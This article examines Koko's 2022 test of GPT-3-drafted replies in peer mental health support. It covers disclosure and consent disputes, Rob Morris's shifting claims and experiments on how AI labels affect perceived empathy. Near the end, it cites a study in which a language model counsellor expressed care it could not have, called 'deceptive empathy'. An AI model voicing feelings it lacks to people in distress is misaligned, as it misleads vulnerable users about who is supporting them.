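# Koko's 2022 test of GPT-3 in peer mental health support

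## How Koko worked and how GPT-3 was added to it

Koko is a nonprofit online service where strangers send each other short supportive messages. In October 2022 it let the volunteers who write these messages draft them with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter on 6 January 2023, in a thread that opens *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. Many readers objected that Koko had experimented on people in distress without their informed consent, meaning their agreement to take part after being told what the study involved and its risks. They also objected that it had no approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. Morris answered that they had misunderstood what Koko did, so the details of the procedure matter to the argument.

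### From Panoply to Koko

Morris had the idea as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. According to Gupta's *He sold his mental-health startup to Airbnb*, Morris fell behind while struggling with depression, took a leave of absence, and then caught up largely thanks to Stack Overflow, a website where strangers answer each other's programming questions for free. He wondered whether strangers could help each other with their mental health in the same way.

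The first attempt was a website called Panoply. A user described a stressful situation in a sentence or two, then wrote down the negative thoughts that came with it, in 500 characters at most. Workers paid a cent per task through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, screened the post for abuse and talk of self-harm. Paid workers and other Panoply users then wrote the replies. Each had first completed a few minutes of training, with a quiz, in one of three techniques: offering sympathy, spotting a distortion in the user's thinking, or proposing a less bleak way to see the situation, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. Other workers vetted the replies before the user saw them. The median wait was nine minutes.

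*Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression* (Morris, Schueller and Picard, 2015) describes a randomised trial of Panoply. The trial had approval from MIT's ethics committee and used a consent form. The researchers asked adults aged 18 to 35 to use either Panoply or a control website for at least 25 minutes a week for three weeks. People on the control site wrote about their troubles in the same way but got no replies. Eighty-four Panoply users and 82 control users completed the study.

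Both groups improved. On a 20-question depression scale, where a score of 16 or more suggests clinically relevant symptoms, the Panoply average fell from 19.4 to 15.8 and the control average from 18.6 to 16.3. The difference between the groups at the end could easily be chance (P = .41). Among people who started at 16 or above, Panoply did better than writing, but that comparison was between 47 people and 44, and the analysis left out another 51 who had opened an account but never filled in the final questionnaire. These results give modest support to a service that required helpers to pass a quiz and checked their replies, whereas Koko later developed into a simpler service.

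Morris founded Koko as a venture-funded company in 2015 with Kareem Kouddous and Fraser Kelton. That December, Union Square Ventures, one of its investors, announced it in *Introducing Koko* (2015) as an app offering "crowdsourced cognitive therapy" for the stress of daily life. The service then moved into other companies' messaging apps. Koko announced a $2.5 million funding round and a chatbot, KokoBot, that would run the service on Kik, Telegram and Facebook Messenger.

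The Kik chatbot brought Koko young users. In MobiHealthNews' *Cognitive therapy startup Koko raises $2.5M, launches chatbot with Kik messaging service*, Kik's founder described teenagers as the app's "primary demographic". *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) reports that a 2017 survey of 496 Koko users found a mean age of just over 18.

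Morris later sold the company to Airbnb and went to work there. According to Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, he left Airbnb in 2021, and Koko returned in 2022 as an add-on to existing online communities. By then it was a nonprofit. An undated conference biography of Morris, HLTH's *Rob Morris, PhD*, gives the nonprofit's reach as more than two million people, "mostly adolescents". Some came from a social network that directed them to Koko after they searched for a worrying term, such as "thinspo" (Fast Company Middle East, *People are using AI for therapy*). Others found Koko on Discord, a chat platform made up of separate communities called servers. Product Hunt's *Koko for Discord* lists the Discord version as running in more than 5,000 servers. Koko offered GPT-3 to its helpers on Discord.

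### An ordinary exchange

A Koko exchange is between two users who don't learn each other's identities. The recipient posts a problem, and the helper, a volunteer with no training as a therapist or counsellor, replies. Koko advertised this peer support on Discord, promising to connect people with "real people who truly get you".

Between them sits Koko Bot, the chatbot that runs the service. The fullest account of what it was like to use comes from Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), for which the outlet tried the service on Discord and found it "rather clunky". The bot first asks the recipient to pick a topic from a list that runs from dating and school to eating disorders and discrimination. The recipient then writes down the problem and marks the "most negative thought" about it. The bot sends the post off to someone else on the network and, while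 the recipient waits, asks them to help another user in turn. (So the same person is often a recipient and a helper within a few minutes.)

Helping someone on Koko takes little effort. Vice's tester was shown a post from someone who had trouble loving themselves and four ways to begin a reply, including "I've been there", "Sorry to hear this :(" and "Other". The helper picks one and adds a few sentences to personalise it, and the bot sends the reply back.

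Koko, as Morris and colleagues described it in 2018, had no private messages or threads, so recipients could not discuss a reply with the person who wrote it. Koko limited posts to 950 characters and replies to 600, and the average reply was about 223 characters, or two or three sentences. Several helpers could reply to the same post, and the archive the researchers used held 72,785 posts and 339,983 replies, or nearly five replies per post. Software and human moderators monitored messages for abuse and for users in crisis, whom they referred to emergency resources.

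In the last step, the recipient rates each reply as good, ok or bad, which is the only measure used. Morris and colleagues explain that longer questionnaires drive people away from a consumer app, and they concede that one question cannot separate replies that made someone feel understood from those that pleased them for some other reason. Recipients also give the rating right after reading the reply, so it cannot show how they felt the next day. In a 2023 thread, Morris reports higher ratings for the messages written with GPT-3 but does not name the scale used.

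### The version with GPT-3

GPT-3 takes a passage of text, called a prompt, and returns a completion intended to match the prompt's pattern. In June 2020, OpenAI opened the model to outside companies through a programming interface and let them adapt it to a particular job by training it further on their own examples (OpenAI, 2020). VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists Koko among the companies that tried the interface before its launch. By the time of the controversy, Koko's advisory board list, which Grohol reproduces, included Koko co-founder Kelton with the affiliation "Product, OpenAI".

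The test changed only how helpers wrote replies. The clearest description is in *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, which draws on a two-minute demonstration video that Morris posted with the thread. A helper who received a post could write a reply alone or choose to write it "With Koko". The second option sent the post to a version of GPT-3 that, according to the article, Koko had fine-tuned (trained further) to respond positively to messages about mental health. The helper could send GPT-3's draft unchanged, edit it, or discard it. Helpers chose the GPT-3 option about half the time.

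In the video, Morris plays the helper. The post is very short and comes from someone having a hard time. GPT-3 drafts a full reply within seconds, which Morris calls "really nice, articulate". The stated aim is to make the helper "more efficient and effective". Because the post is so short, the draft can only have been general, and a helper would have had to add anything they knew about the problem.

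Morris called this a "co-pilot" approach, with humans supervising the AI. In Koko's statement *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), published after the criticism began, he compared the draft to the starter message a social network supplies for a friend's birthday. The comparison fits Koko's old stock openers better than GPT-3. A helper had to add to an opener like "I've been there", but a GPT-3 draft was a complete reply that could be sent as it was. Some helpers evidently did little more than send it, since Morris told Vice that with time one could pick out messages the helper had left "largely unedited". The number of such messages is unknown, and Grohol fairly complains that Morris never gave a figure for how much of the text, or how many of the replies, a human had substantially changed. An AI-assisted message could therefore be anything from a helper's own reply with a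 borrowed phrase to GPT-3 text that a human had only approved.

In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI listed keeping "a human in the loop" and limiting the length of inputs and outputs among the constraints that can make text generation safer. Koko did both, but the human was an untrained volunteer, quite possibly a teenager, who may have come to the service shortly before with a problem of their own.

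### What each side was told

Helpers knew that a machine was offering to write for them. The option carried Koko's name, and a line on the screen described the draft as an idea from a robot. They did not know that the robot was GPT-3, according to a May 2023 report in *Nature*. Morris wrote on Twitter that "everyone knew about the feature", which could be true even if helpers did not know which model it used.

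Recipients saw the helper's message with the note "(written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". The note did not mention GPT-3 or OpenAI, and it was the same whether the helper had rewritten the draft or sent it unchanged. Recipients already knew Koko Bot as the bot that asked for their problem and brought back the answer. In 2018, it usually responded to a post by thanking the user for sharing and saying it was sending the post to the community. Koko had tested replies in the bot's own name in experiments in 2016 and 2018, but other users had written them. A recipient in 2022 could reasonably have taken "collaboration" to mean that the bot had helped with delivery or with one of the stock openers.

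Morris told Gizmodo, for *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that the note was not the only disclosure and that Koko explained the bot's role in writing messages to people when they joined. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, citing *New Scientist*, reports that users do not appear to have been alerted up front. Neither Morris's thread nor Koko's statement includes the explanation Morris says people received when they joined. Whether the notices were adequate is a question for the discussion of consent.

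The helper used GPT-3, and the recipient did not chat with it, although some people at first assumed otherwise. Morris said in a statement reprinted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2023) that Koko was "not pairing people up to chat with GPT-3", which is accurate as to the mechanics. A recipient got one short message, which another person had at least had the chance to stop, and could not reply to it. Someone who confides in a chatbot gets its words directly and can answer them, and each answer leads to more machine text, so a bad turn early on can grow worse over an hour.

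Chatbot users are better placed in another respect, because they can know they are dealing with software. People who open Woebot, a fully automated mental health app, learn this from the app and can decide how much to value its sympathetic messages. Koko's recipients had asked for help from a person. A person sent the message they received, but GPT-3 might have written all of it, and they could not tell from the note underneath whether it had.

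### When the test ran

Most reports put the test in October 2022. These include Gizmodo's, which interviewed Morris, and a NowThis piece archived by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The database's own entry, *Startup Misled Research Participants about GPT-3 Use in Mental Healthcare Support*, dates the incident to 1 December 2022 without explanation. October is better supported. An October test could not have used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, although Gizmodo's headline and several others say it did.

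The length of the test is less certain. Morris told Gizmodo that Koko ended it after "a few days", and he wrote in his thread that Koko withdrew the feature "pretty quickly", but the thread gives no start or end date. A few days is a short time for the roughly 30,000 messages Morris reported. In about a month of 2016, Koko collected some 43,600 replies from peers, or around 1,400 a day, and at that rate 30,000 would have taken three weeks. Koko may well have been several times busier by 2022, which would make the two statements consistent, but Morris's thread gives no daily figures.

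## What Morris reported in January 2023 and what he later corrected

Koko never published a paper or a dataset on the test, so nearly everything known about the results comes from Morris's Twitter thread of 6 January 2023, which Upcarta reproduces in full, and from what he told journalists afterwards. In the thread, Morris gave two favourable results and then an unfavourable verdict. Much of the later confusion came from readers who mistook the verdict for a third result.

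### The thread

After the opening claim about 4,000 people, Morris asked, "What happens if GPT-3 helps as well?" Koko had tried this on "about 30,000 messages". Recipients rated the messages written with GPT-3 significantly higher than those humans wrote alone (p < .001). Response times "went down 50%, to well under a minute".

Koko had nevertheless withdrawn the feature. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine," Morris explained, "it didn't work." He found simulated empathy "weird, empty". He said "I understand" sounds inauthentic from a machine because it has no lived experience. A machine also spends no effort, or none that people can appreciate, and he thought a reply generated in three seconds "feels cheap somehow", however elegant. Morris compared an e-card with a physical card, where we might value the sender's trip to the shop to choose the card and the trouble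 of mailing it, even if the words are the same.

The point about effort fits Koko better than the point about experience. A helper who sends a GPT-3 draft has lived experience and may well sympathise, just as someone who sends an e-card may be very fond of the recipient. But the draft removes the effort that shows somebody stopped to think about you. This only matters to recipients who know how little effort went in. Those recipients should have rated the replies lower, but according to Morris they rated them higher.

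Morris thought machines could "probably" overcome the problem, especially if they built a rapport with the user over time, and he cited Woebot data suggesting that its users form bonds with it. He had asked ChatGPT to flatter him and act as if it cared, and he "genuinely felt a little bad" when it later replied that it couldn't. He wondered whether people long so much for attention that they will convince themselves a machine is giving it. He also cited a warning from Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who writes about people and technology, that the machine may begin "as a solution" and end up "a usurper". The thread includes two statistics, but it is closer to a short essay on empathy than to a research report.

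### What the figures can bear

Dividing 30,000 messages by 4,000 people gives 7.5 each, which is possible even in a test that lasted a few days. The average post in Koko's 2018 archive drew nearly five replies, so someone who posted twice could have received that many.

Morris's wording, "We did this on about 30,000 messages", does not make clear what he was counting. Gizmodo took the 30,000 to be AI-assisted messages that helpers sent. According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, it was the number of posts for which Koko offered helpers a draft. Helpers accepted about half the drafts, so by that count they would have sent about 15,000 AI-assisted messages, or fewer than four per recipient.

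The p-value doesn't measure how much better recipients rated the AI-assisted messages. If recipients liked both kinds of message equally, a gap as large as the one Koko saw would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but in samples this large the gap could still be tiny. Suppose recipients rated 30,000 messages of each kind, and called 60% of the human-written ones and 61.5% of the AI-assisted ones "good". No recipient would notice that difference, yet its p-value is about 0.0002, well below Morris's threshold. With 15,000 ratings of each kind, a gap of about two percentage points would be enough to meet the threshold. If most recipients didn't rate their messages, the gap must have been wider, roughly four points with 3,000 ratings of each kind. The closest Morris came to giving a size was telling Fast Company Middle East that ratings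 were "much better with GPT-3".

These calculations treat every rating as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. One person could rate several replies, and some people call nearly everything good. If, in the first example, 4,000 people in each group gave 7.5 ratings each, and two ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.2 (0 means unrelated, 1 means they always move together), the ratings would carry as much information as a sample of independent ratings less than half the size. The p-value for the same gap would then rise to about 0.013. Morris did not mention whether Koko allowed for this.

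A more serious weakness is that Koko did not assign the drafts at random. Helpers chose, post by post, whether to use GPT-3, so the two sets of messages may differ in who wrote them and which posts they answered. Perhaps helpers took the draft for short, general posts like the one in the demonstration video and used their own words when someone described a complicated family situation. If short posts are easier to answer well, the comparison would overstate how much GPT-3 helped. It could just as well understate it, because some helpers who took the draft might otherwise have written little more than "Sorry to hear this". Koko knew how to avoid this problem, since Morris and colleagues had randomly assigned users in their 2018 experiment.

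"Response time" could mean the time a helper spends on a reply or the time a recipient waits for one, and journalists interpreted it in several ways. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says that helpers who accepted a draft responded twice as fast as those who didn't, while *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* says that response times fell across the whole service. Vice reported the figure as a change in response *rates*, which are a different measure.

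The 50% fall, from less than two minutes to well under one, most likely refers to the time helpers spent writing. The average Koko reply in 2018 was 223 characters long, which takes about a minute to type at 40 words a minute. If so, recipients' waits, which also included the time taken to find a helper, shortened by a minute at most. The figure also suggests limits on how closely helpers supervised GPT-3. In well under a minute, they had to read a stranger's post, read the draft and decide whether to send it, which left little time for rewriting.

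Morris did not report whether recipients felt less distressed afterwards, and Grohol doubts that Koko measured harm at all. An average rating would be a poor way to detect harm, because a few badly misjudged replies would hardly change the average. On a service for people in distress, those few replies could matter more than a slight improvement in all the others.

### "Once people learned"

Morris's sentence about people learning that a machine had co-created the messages came soon after the ratings and looked like the next finding. Read that way, it would mean that recipients liked the messages until Koko told them about the machine, and that Koko had deceived them until then. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that more than 1,200 people responded to Morris's first tweet, most of them critically.

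Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) reports that Morris posted what he called "some important clarification" on Saturday 7 January. He conceded that he could have worded his first tweet better, but insisted that the feature was "opt-in" and that everyone had known about it while it was live. If anything, this made the disputed sentence harder to explain, because people who already knew about the feature could not have learned about it later. Felton (2023), in *Controversial Experiment Saw Mental Health Support Provided Using AI*, noted that critics had spotted the conflict within days.

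Morris then explained the sentence to several journalists, and his explanations don't quite match. He told Vice that he had not stated it clearly, and that recipients had seen the note about Koko Bot from the start and still preferred the AI-assisted messages. He said the problem arose with repeated exposure, because "as you start to pick up on the flavor of these messages over time", you can see which ones the helper barely touched. He qualified this with "at least to me" and "in my opinion". He also said that recipients "could decide to read or not" the note, so some of them may have rated the messages highly without reading it.

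In Gizmodo's account, Morris said explicitly that "people" meant himself and his team. He said that GPT-3's messages were well written but formulaic, and that messages "just felt better in some way" when he could sense that a human had written more of them. He told Fast Company Middle East that he "misspoke" in the thread, and again described his own reaction. He said the replies seemed right, "But I don't feel supported." He had spent a year "playing with this", so he had been exposed to GPT-3's style for much longer than any recipient could have been through the test.

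Two other versions again refer to Koko's users. In NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health* (2023), the "people" are the peer supporters (the helpers), and the wording was "an unfortunate typo". This may be a confusion, since Morris mentioned peer supporters in his clarifying tweets to explain who had used GPT-3. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* (May 2023) is close to the original reading. In the magazine's paraphrase, users could often tell when a bot had written a response, and disliked such responses once they knew. In the direct quotation, Morris says that what "we prefer" is "the messiness of human interactions", even if that means less efficiency and lower quality. If the paraphrase is right, Koko did observe something about its users, and what Morris told Gizmodo was wrong. But the magazine gives no figures and no description of how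 Koko found this out.

The explanation Morris gave Gizmodo doesn't fit his sentence well. He and his team built the feature, so they can't have "learned" that a machine was co-writing the messages. They could have learned to recognise its style, which is the experience he described to both Gizmodo and Vice. The deception reading is harder to support, because Koko would have had to tell recipients at some point that GPT-3 had helped write their messages and then collect another round of ratings. Morris never described either step. Most probably he was describing his own disenchantment in words that sounded like an observation of users. Some recipients may have come to feel the same way, but nobody reported a measured fall in their ratings after disclosure.

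Koko's team therefore withdrew the feature on its own judgement, against the ratings. Morris told Insider that the option "felt like an inauthentic experience" and told Gizmodo that it "felt kind of sterile". He told Vice that Koko had "pulled the feature anyway", and that he wrote the thread as "a thought piece" to temper enthusiasm about GPT-3 replacing therapists. A team that reads many messages may well notice something that a rating of good, ok or bad misses, so its impression is a reasonable ground for dropping a feature, but it is weak support for a public claim about how simulated empathy feels to the people who receive it.

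Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Morris shared a post from Koko's blog on Monday 9 January. In it Koko repeated that offering helpers a GPT-3 draft "improved response ratings", again without figures, and left out both the response times and the claim about people learning of the machine's role. Morris now compared the let-down to LinkedIn, where the fourth "congratulations on your work anniversary" message rings less true than one from somebody who knows you. This fits the idea that the AI-assisted messages lose their appeal with repetition, since the first LinkedIn message may be quite welcome. His view of machines had also hardened since Friday, when he thought they could "probably" overcome the problem. According to the blog post, humans show "an empathy and specificity that machines can't mimic".

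### How the first reading survived

Some outlets revised their stories. The updated version of New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) says that recipients had at first seemed to be "completely unaware" for a period, then gives Morris's denial and the wording of the note. Popular Science quoted his clarifications but still wrote that Koko had generated responses "without informing recipients". The update to Edwards's Ars Technica article corrects a point of law, but the body still says that people rated the replies highly "until they learned they were written by AI". *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says that users "stopped rating" the messages highly once they learned the truth, which presents an ambiguous sentence as a measured result. NDTV's *Mental Health App Koko Tested AI Chatbot On Users, Faces Backlash* went further, claiming that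 Koko had swapped "genuine professionals" for a chatbot without its customers' knowledge. Koko's helpers were not professionals, and they were still involved during the test.

Later accounts tended to leave out the ratings. An AFP report from October 2023, which Inquirer Technology published as *Can chatbots be therapists?* (2023), misdates the test to February and says Koko found that automated responses "simply did not work as therapy". That December, Rein's *TikTok*, a video script for the magazine OpenMind, told viewers that Koko's chatbots failed because "patients" knew the sympathy was empty. Yet the only recipient reaction Koko is known to have measured was favourable.

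The mistakes were still appearing in 2026. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) states that the controversy led Koko to remove the feature, but Koko had removed it before Morris wrote the thread that started the controversy. The article covers a lecture by Anat Perry, who compares how people perceive empathetic responses from humans and from AI, and who first became interested in the subject when she came across Koko.

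## What controlled studies show about AI-written support

Morris's thread mixed two questions: whether a machine's help improves the wording of a supportive message, and whether the same words lose value for a reader who knows a machine helped write them. Koko's 2022 test can't separate the two questions, because AI-assisted messages differed from ordinary ones in both their wording and the note underneath. An experiment can separate them by changing one of these and holding the other fixed, and Koko had run such an experiment five years before the thread.

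### Koko's robot experiments

In August and September 2016, Koko tried a bot that answered new posts with old replies. Software searched the archive for a similar post, first by matching distinctive words and then by estimating how close the two texts were in meaning. Koko set the similarity threshold so that the software would find a match for about one post in ten. The bot then took a well-rated reply to the old post and presented it as its own, introducing it with "I may have an idea that might help".

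Users rated 79.2% of the 3,770 recycled replies ok or good, but they rated fresh replies from peers considerably higher. Some of the gap came from mistakes. The bot mistook at least one male user for a female, and some recycled replies included personal history along the lines of "I've also struggled with an eating disorder". But users also thought a robot had written the replies, so the 2016 comparison has the same flaw as the 2022 one.

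The experiment that Morris and colleagues ran in January 2018 removed the flaw. All 1,284 participants, who were new to Koko, got replies that peers had written. For two-thirds of them the bot announced the first reply with "Someone replied to your post." For the other third, chosen at random, it said "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought." In the first group 60.6% rated the reply good, against 51.6% in the second. This is a label effect: ratings changed because of what people believed about the author, while the quality of the writing stayed the same. Given the sample size, the true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives P = .02 and its results section P < .01. The reported chi-square, 9.23 with two degrees of freedom, works out at .0099, so the abstract is probably the one in error.)

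The label did not isolate users' attitudes toward robots, though. Koko hoped the label's apologetic tone would make users lenient, but conceded that it might have made them more critical. Peers also write as people who have had similar problems, which sounds false from a robot whatever the reader thinks of robots. But Koko could not check whether users believed a robot had written the reply, and if many didn't, the real effect is larger than the measured one.

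The paper's discussion already includes the thread's points about lived experience and effort, as well as Sherry Turkle's warning. Morris's remark about simulated empathy therefore had experimental support, but it came from a 2018 experiment that presented replies as written entirely by a robot. The experiment showed that this label lowered ratings, but didn't test whether lived experience or effort was the reason.

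### Whether AI help improves the words

The controlled study most similar to Koko's test began in April 2021, eighteen months earlier. Sharma, Lin and colleagues recruited 300 users of TalkLife, a large peer support platform, for *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) and asked each to answer ten old posts. The researchers randomly gave 139 of them access to a program named HAILEY, while the other 161 wrote alone. HAILEY suggested changes to replies that supporters had already started, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" or adding a question at the end. Supporters could accept, reword or ignore each suggestion.

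The participants had consented to a study, and nobody in distress received their replies. The researchers ran the study outside the TalkLife platform, filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, and had other TalkLife users compare the replies. These judges found the AI-assisted reply more empathic 46.9% of the time and the unaided one 37.4% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Excluding ties, AI-assisted replies won about 56% of comparisons, a modest edge. The study's headline figure, a 19.6% increase in empathy, comes from software that scores replies from 0 to 6. The average score was 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without. The human judgments deserve more weight because a program built to add empathic phrases will tend to score well on software that detects them.

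Most of the benefit went to participants who found the replies hard to write. Among the 91 who reported this difficulty, the score was 39% higher with HAILEY, against 12% for everyone else. The judges barely distinguished between the AI-assisted and unaided replies of the others (44.6% to 41.5%). However, participants reported their difficulties at the end, when using HAILEY could already have affected how hard the task seemed.

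The study also shows how Koko's comparison could mislead. About 22% of the supporters who had access to HAILEY never consulted it, and their replies averaged 1.13, below the 1.48 of the group without access. Evidently these supporters were weaker or less careful writers to begin with. If Sharma and colleagues had compared users of HAILEY with non-users, as Koko compared helpers who took the draft with helpers who didn't, they would have found a gap of roughly 0.8 points, nearly three times the 0.29 from the randomised comparison. The bias on Koko may have been smaller or run the other way.

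Supporters flagged 2.9% of HAILEY's suggestions as inappropriate or unsafe, mostly because they were irrelevant, although one was the insult "It's a bad face". One participant complained that "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A draft that claims an experience its sender never had is worse than a formulaic one, and a hurried helper could easily send it without noticing.

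### What the label costs

Newer language models write much better replies, but labelling a reply as AI still makes it less effective. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation of their own and then read a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat, with a label that sometimes misstated the source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. According to a later paper, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate.

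*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, and only the label varied. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when the label named a human. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This fits Morris's point about lived experience, since practical advice, such as how to sleep better, doesn't depend on the writer having had the same problem.

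The best recent estimate of how much an AI label lowers ratings comes from two experiments on relationship advice in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). The experiments independently varied the true author (a person or GPT-4) and the author named to readers. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by d = 0.26, where d is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. If you paired a random reader of each label, the one who saw "AI" would give the lower rating about 57% of the time. GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice by d = 0.53, about twice the effect of the label.

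Their first experiment, with 641 participants, found no effect of labeling advice as AI-written that met the researchers' threshold for significance. But average ratings were less favorable under the AI label in all eight comparisons, so a small effect is more likely than none. More relevant to Koko, 31% of the original sample couldn't correctly recall their instructions, although the researchers had reminded them three times who had supposedly written the advice. A bracketed note about Koko Bot under a short message would have been even easier to miss. Among readers who did notice the label, correctly labeled GPT-4 advice still rated higher for quality than correctly labeled human advice, averaging 3.91 out of 5 compared with 3.64.

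These participants were judging advice about somebody else's relationship, and the researchers had picked the texts that seemed most human, so neither figure transfers directly to people in distress. GPT-4 also writes much better than GPT-3. Still, the higher ratings Morris reported for AI-assisted messages, despite a visible note, are unsurprising given these figures.

AI's lead over humans in empathy ratings depends on who writes the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose on each trial between a human reply and one from ChatGPT, always truthfully labelled. Readers rated ChatGPT's replies about 0.8 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher when trained crisis responders and the best-rated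 amateurs had written them. Koko's untrained helpers were probably closer to the undergraduate assistants.

### When a person and a machine share the credit

Most of these experiments credited the text to a single author, whereas Koko's note credited two. The closest test of a joint label comes from medicine. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to patients' questions, credited to a physician, an AI chatbot, or both. In the first study, the AI label lowered ratings of empathy by d = 0.27, and the joint label lowered them almost as much, by d = 0.26. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow the advice under either label that mentioned AI.

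Koko's recipients expected a peer rather than a doctor, and "Koko Bot" was a vaguer phrase than "AI". But the result undermines an assumption behind the co-pilot design, that readers will treat a message as human if a human approved it. Rubin and colleagues found something similar without a joint label. Participants rated supposedly human replies as less empathic when they suspected that AI had helped. That finding is weaker evidence, because a reader who dislikes a reply may suspect a machine for that reason.

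Only one of these experiments follows the sequence in Morris's disputed sentence, in which people like a message and then learn that a machine helped write it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) had 261 people in Japan rate a text's author, told them that AI had produced some share of the text, from 0 to 100%, and asked them to rate the author again. The texts, all actually written by AI, ranged from encyclopedia entries to a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. Disclosure generally made the author seem less caring and less trustworthy, especially for social and personal writing. Readers attributed this to a loss of sincerity and effort. The effect Morris described with "once people learned" is therefore real, whether or not anyone at Koko observed it.

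However, a perceived lack of effort is an odd explanation for the label effect. In Wenger and colleagues' first two studies, people who knew that ChatGPT had written a reply still judged it more effortful than the human ones. They may have been judging by its length and detail. Perhaps readers hold a lack of effort against a person who gets a machine to answer for them, but not against a machine that answers in its own name. If so, Koko's arrangement was more exposed to the problem than an openly automated service would be. No experiment has compared the two directly.

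### Whether familiarity helps

Morris told Vice that the trouble came with repeated exposure. There is little controlled evidence on exposure, and it suggests the opposite. In Nakano and colleagues' study, readers who knew more about AI minded its involvement less. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to AI-written text. But the measured effects show no obvious decline. The nine-point drop on Koko in 2018 is equivalent to roughly 0.18 on a comparable scale, and most of the more recent experiments that detected an effect put it between 0.2 and 0.3. Differences in materials and readers could hide a trend in either direction.

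Knowing that support comes from a machine can even help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved how they felt afterwards. They also expected little empathy from a machine, so the support exceeded their expectations. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that both benefits rest on beliefs that may change as people gain experience. For example, people who come to expect warmth from software can be disappointed by it.

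The experiments above mostly measure people's reactions within minutes of reading a message, so they don't test the growing dislike that Morris described. Testing that would require sending the same people AI-assisted messages for weeks and tracking their ratings.

### The helper's side

In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied the people who write support messages rather than the recipients. They built a writing assistant into a copy of Reddit, had 15 people with experience of online mental health communities each use it to answer four or five posts, and then interviewed them. The tool could draft a whole reply, as Koko's did, or suggest edits to one the user had written, as HAILEY did.

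Many participants said the drafts made it easier to start a reply. Eight of the 15 mainly read peer support communities without posting, largely because they feared saying the wrong thing, and several said they would now be more willing to reply. On a service that depends on volunteers, that willingness could matter more than slightly better wording. Other participants found the drafts generic, or spent so long rewriting one to sound like themselves that it saved them no work.

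The order of work affected whether people felt a reply was their own. Those who wrote first and then took suggestions described a collaboration, while some who began from an AI draft felt they were only cleaning up the machine's text. Koko's helpers also began from a GPT-3 draft. One participant worried that easy replies detach writers from the person who is suffering, since they no longer have to think about how that person feels. Another imagined how a poster in crisis would react to finding out about the AI: "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment". Kim and colleagues also describe "authorship spillover", in which readers who know that such a tool exists begin to doubt the replies people wrote themselves. The study identified these risks through 15 interviews, none of them with recipients, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

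This arrangement is in use today. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 safety assessment, describes Sonar, a service for schools in which AI suggests replies and human coaches send them. Sonar reaches more than 25,000 young people in nine US states. The assessment rates Sonar's risk as minimal, mainly because trained staff step in quickly during a crisis, but warns that coaches may come to approve suggestions without thinking.

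### How many people now ask a machine

Many people now turn to AI for the kind of attention Morris wondered about in his thread. Common Sense Media cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, which found that about three in ten young adults used AI chatbots or apps for mental health support. Festor and colleagues cite surveys finding that a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support and that 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly used it as a conversation partner, a broader category than emotional support.

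These people are mostly having conversations, while the experiments above mostly concern single replies, where AI does best. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), three clinical psychologists compared whole counselling sessions led by trained peers with matched sessions led by a language model. The model followed the therapeutic method more closely than the peers did, but it lectured, missed important disclosures and expressed care it could not have, which the researchers call "deceptive empathy".

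Heavy use of AI support doesn't show that people prefer it to human support, since it is also free and available at any hour. When Wenger and colleagues made AI and human replies equally easy to choose, people picked the human reply in 57 to 62% of trials across the first three studies. They knowingly picked the AI in the rest, around four in ten.

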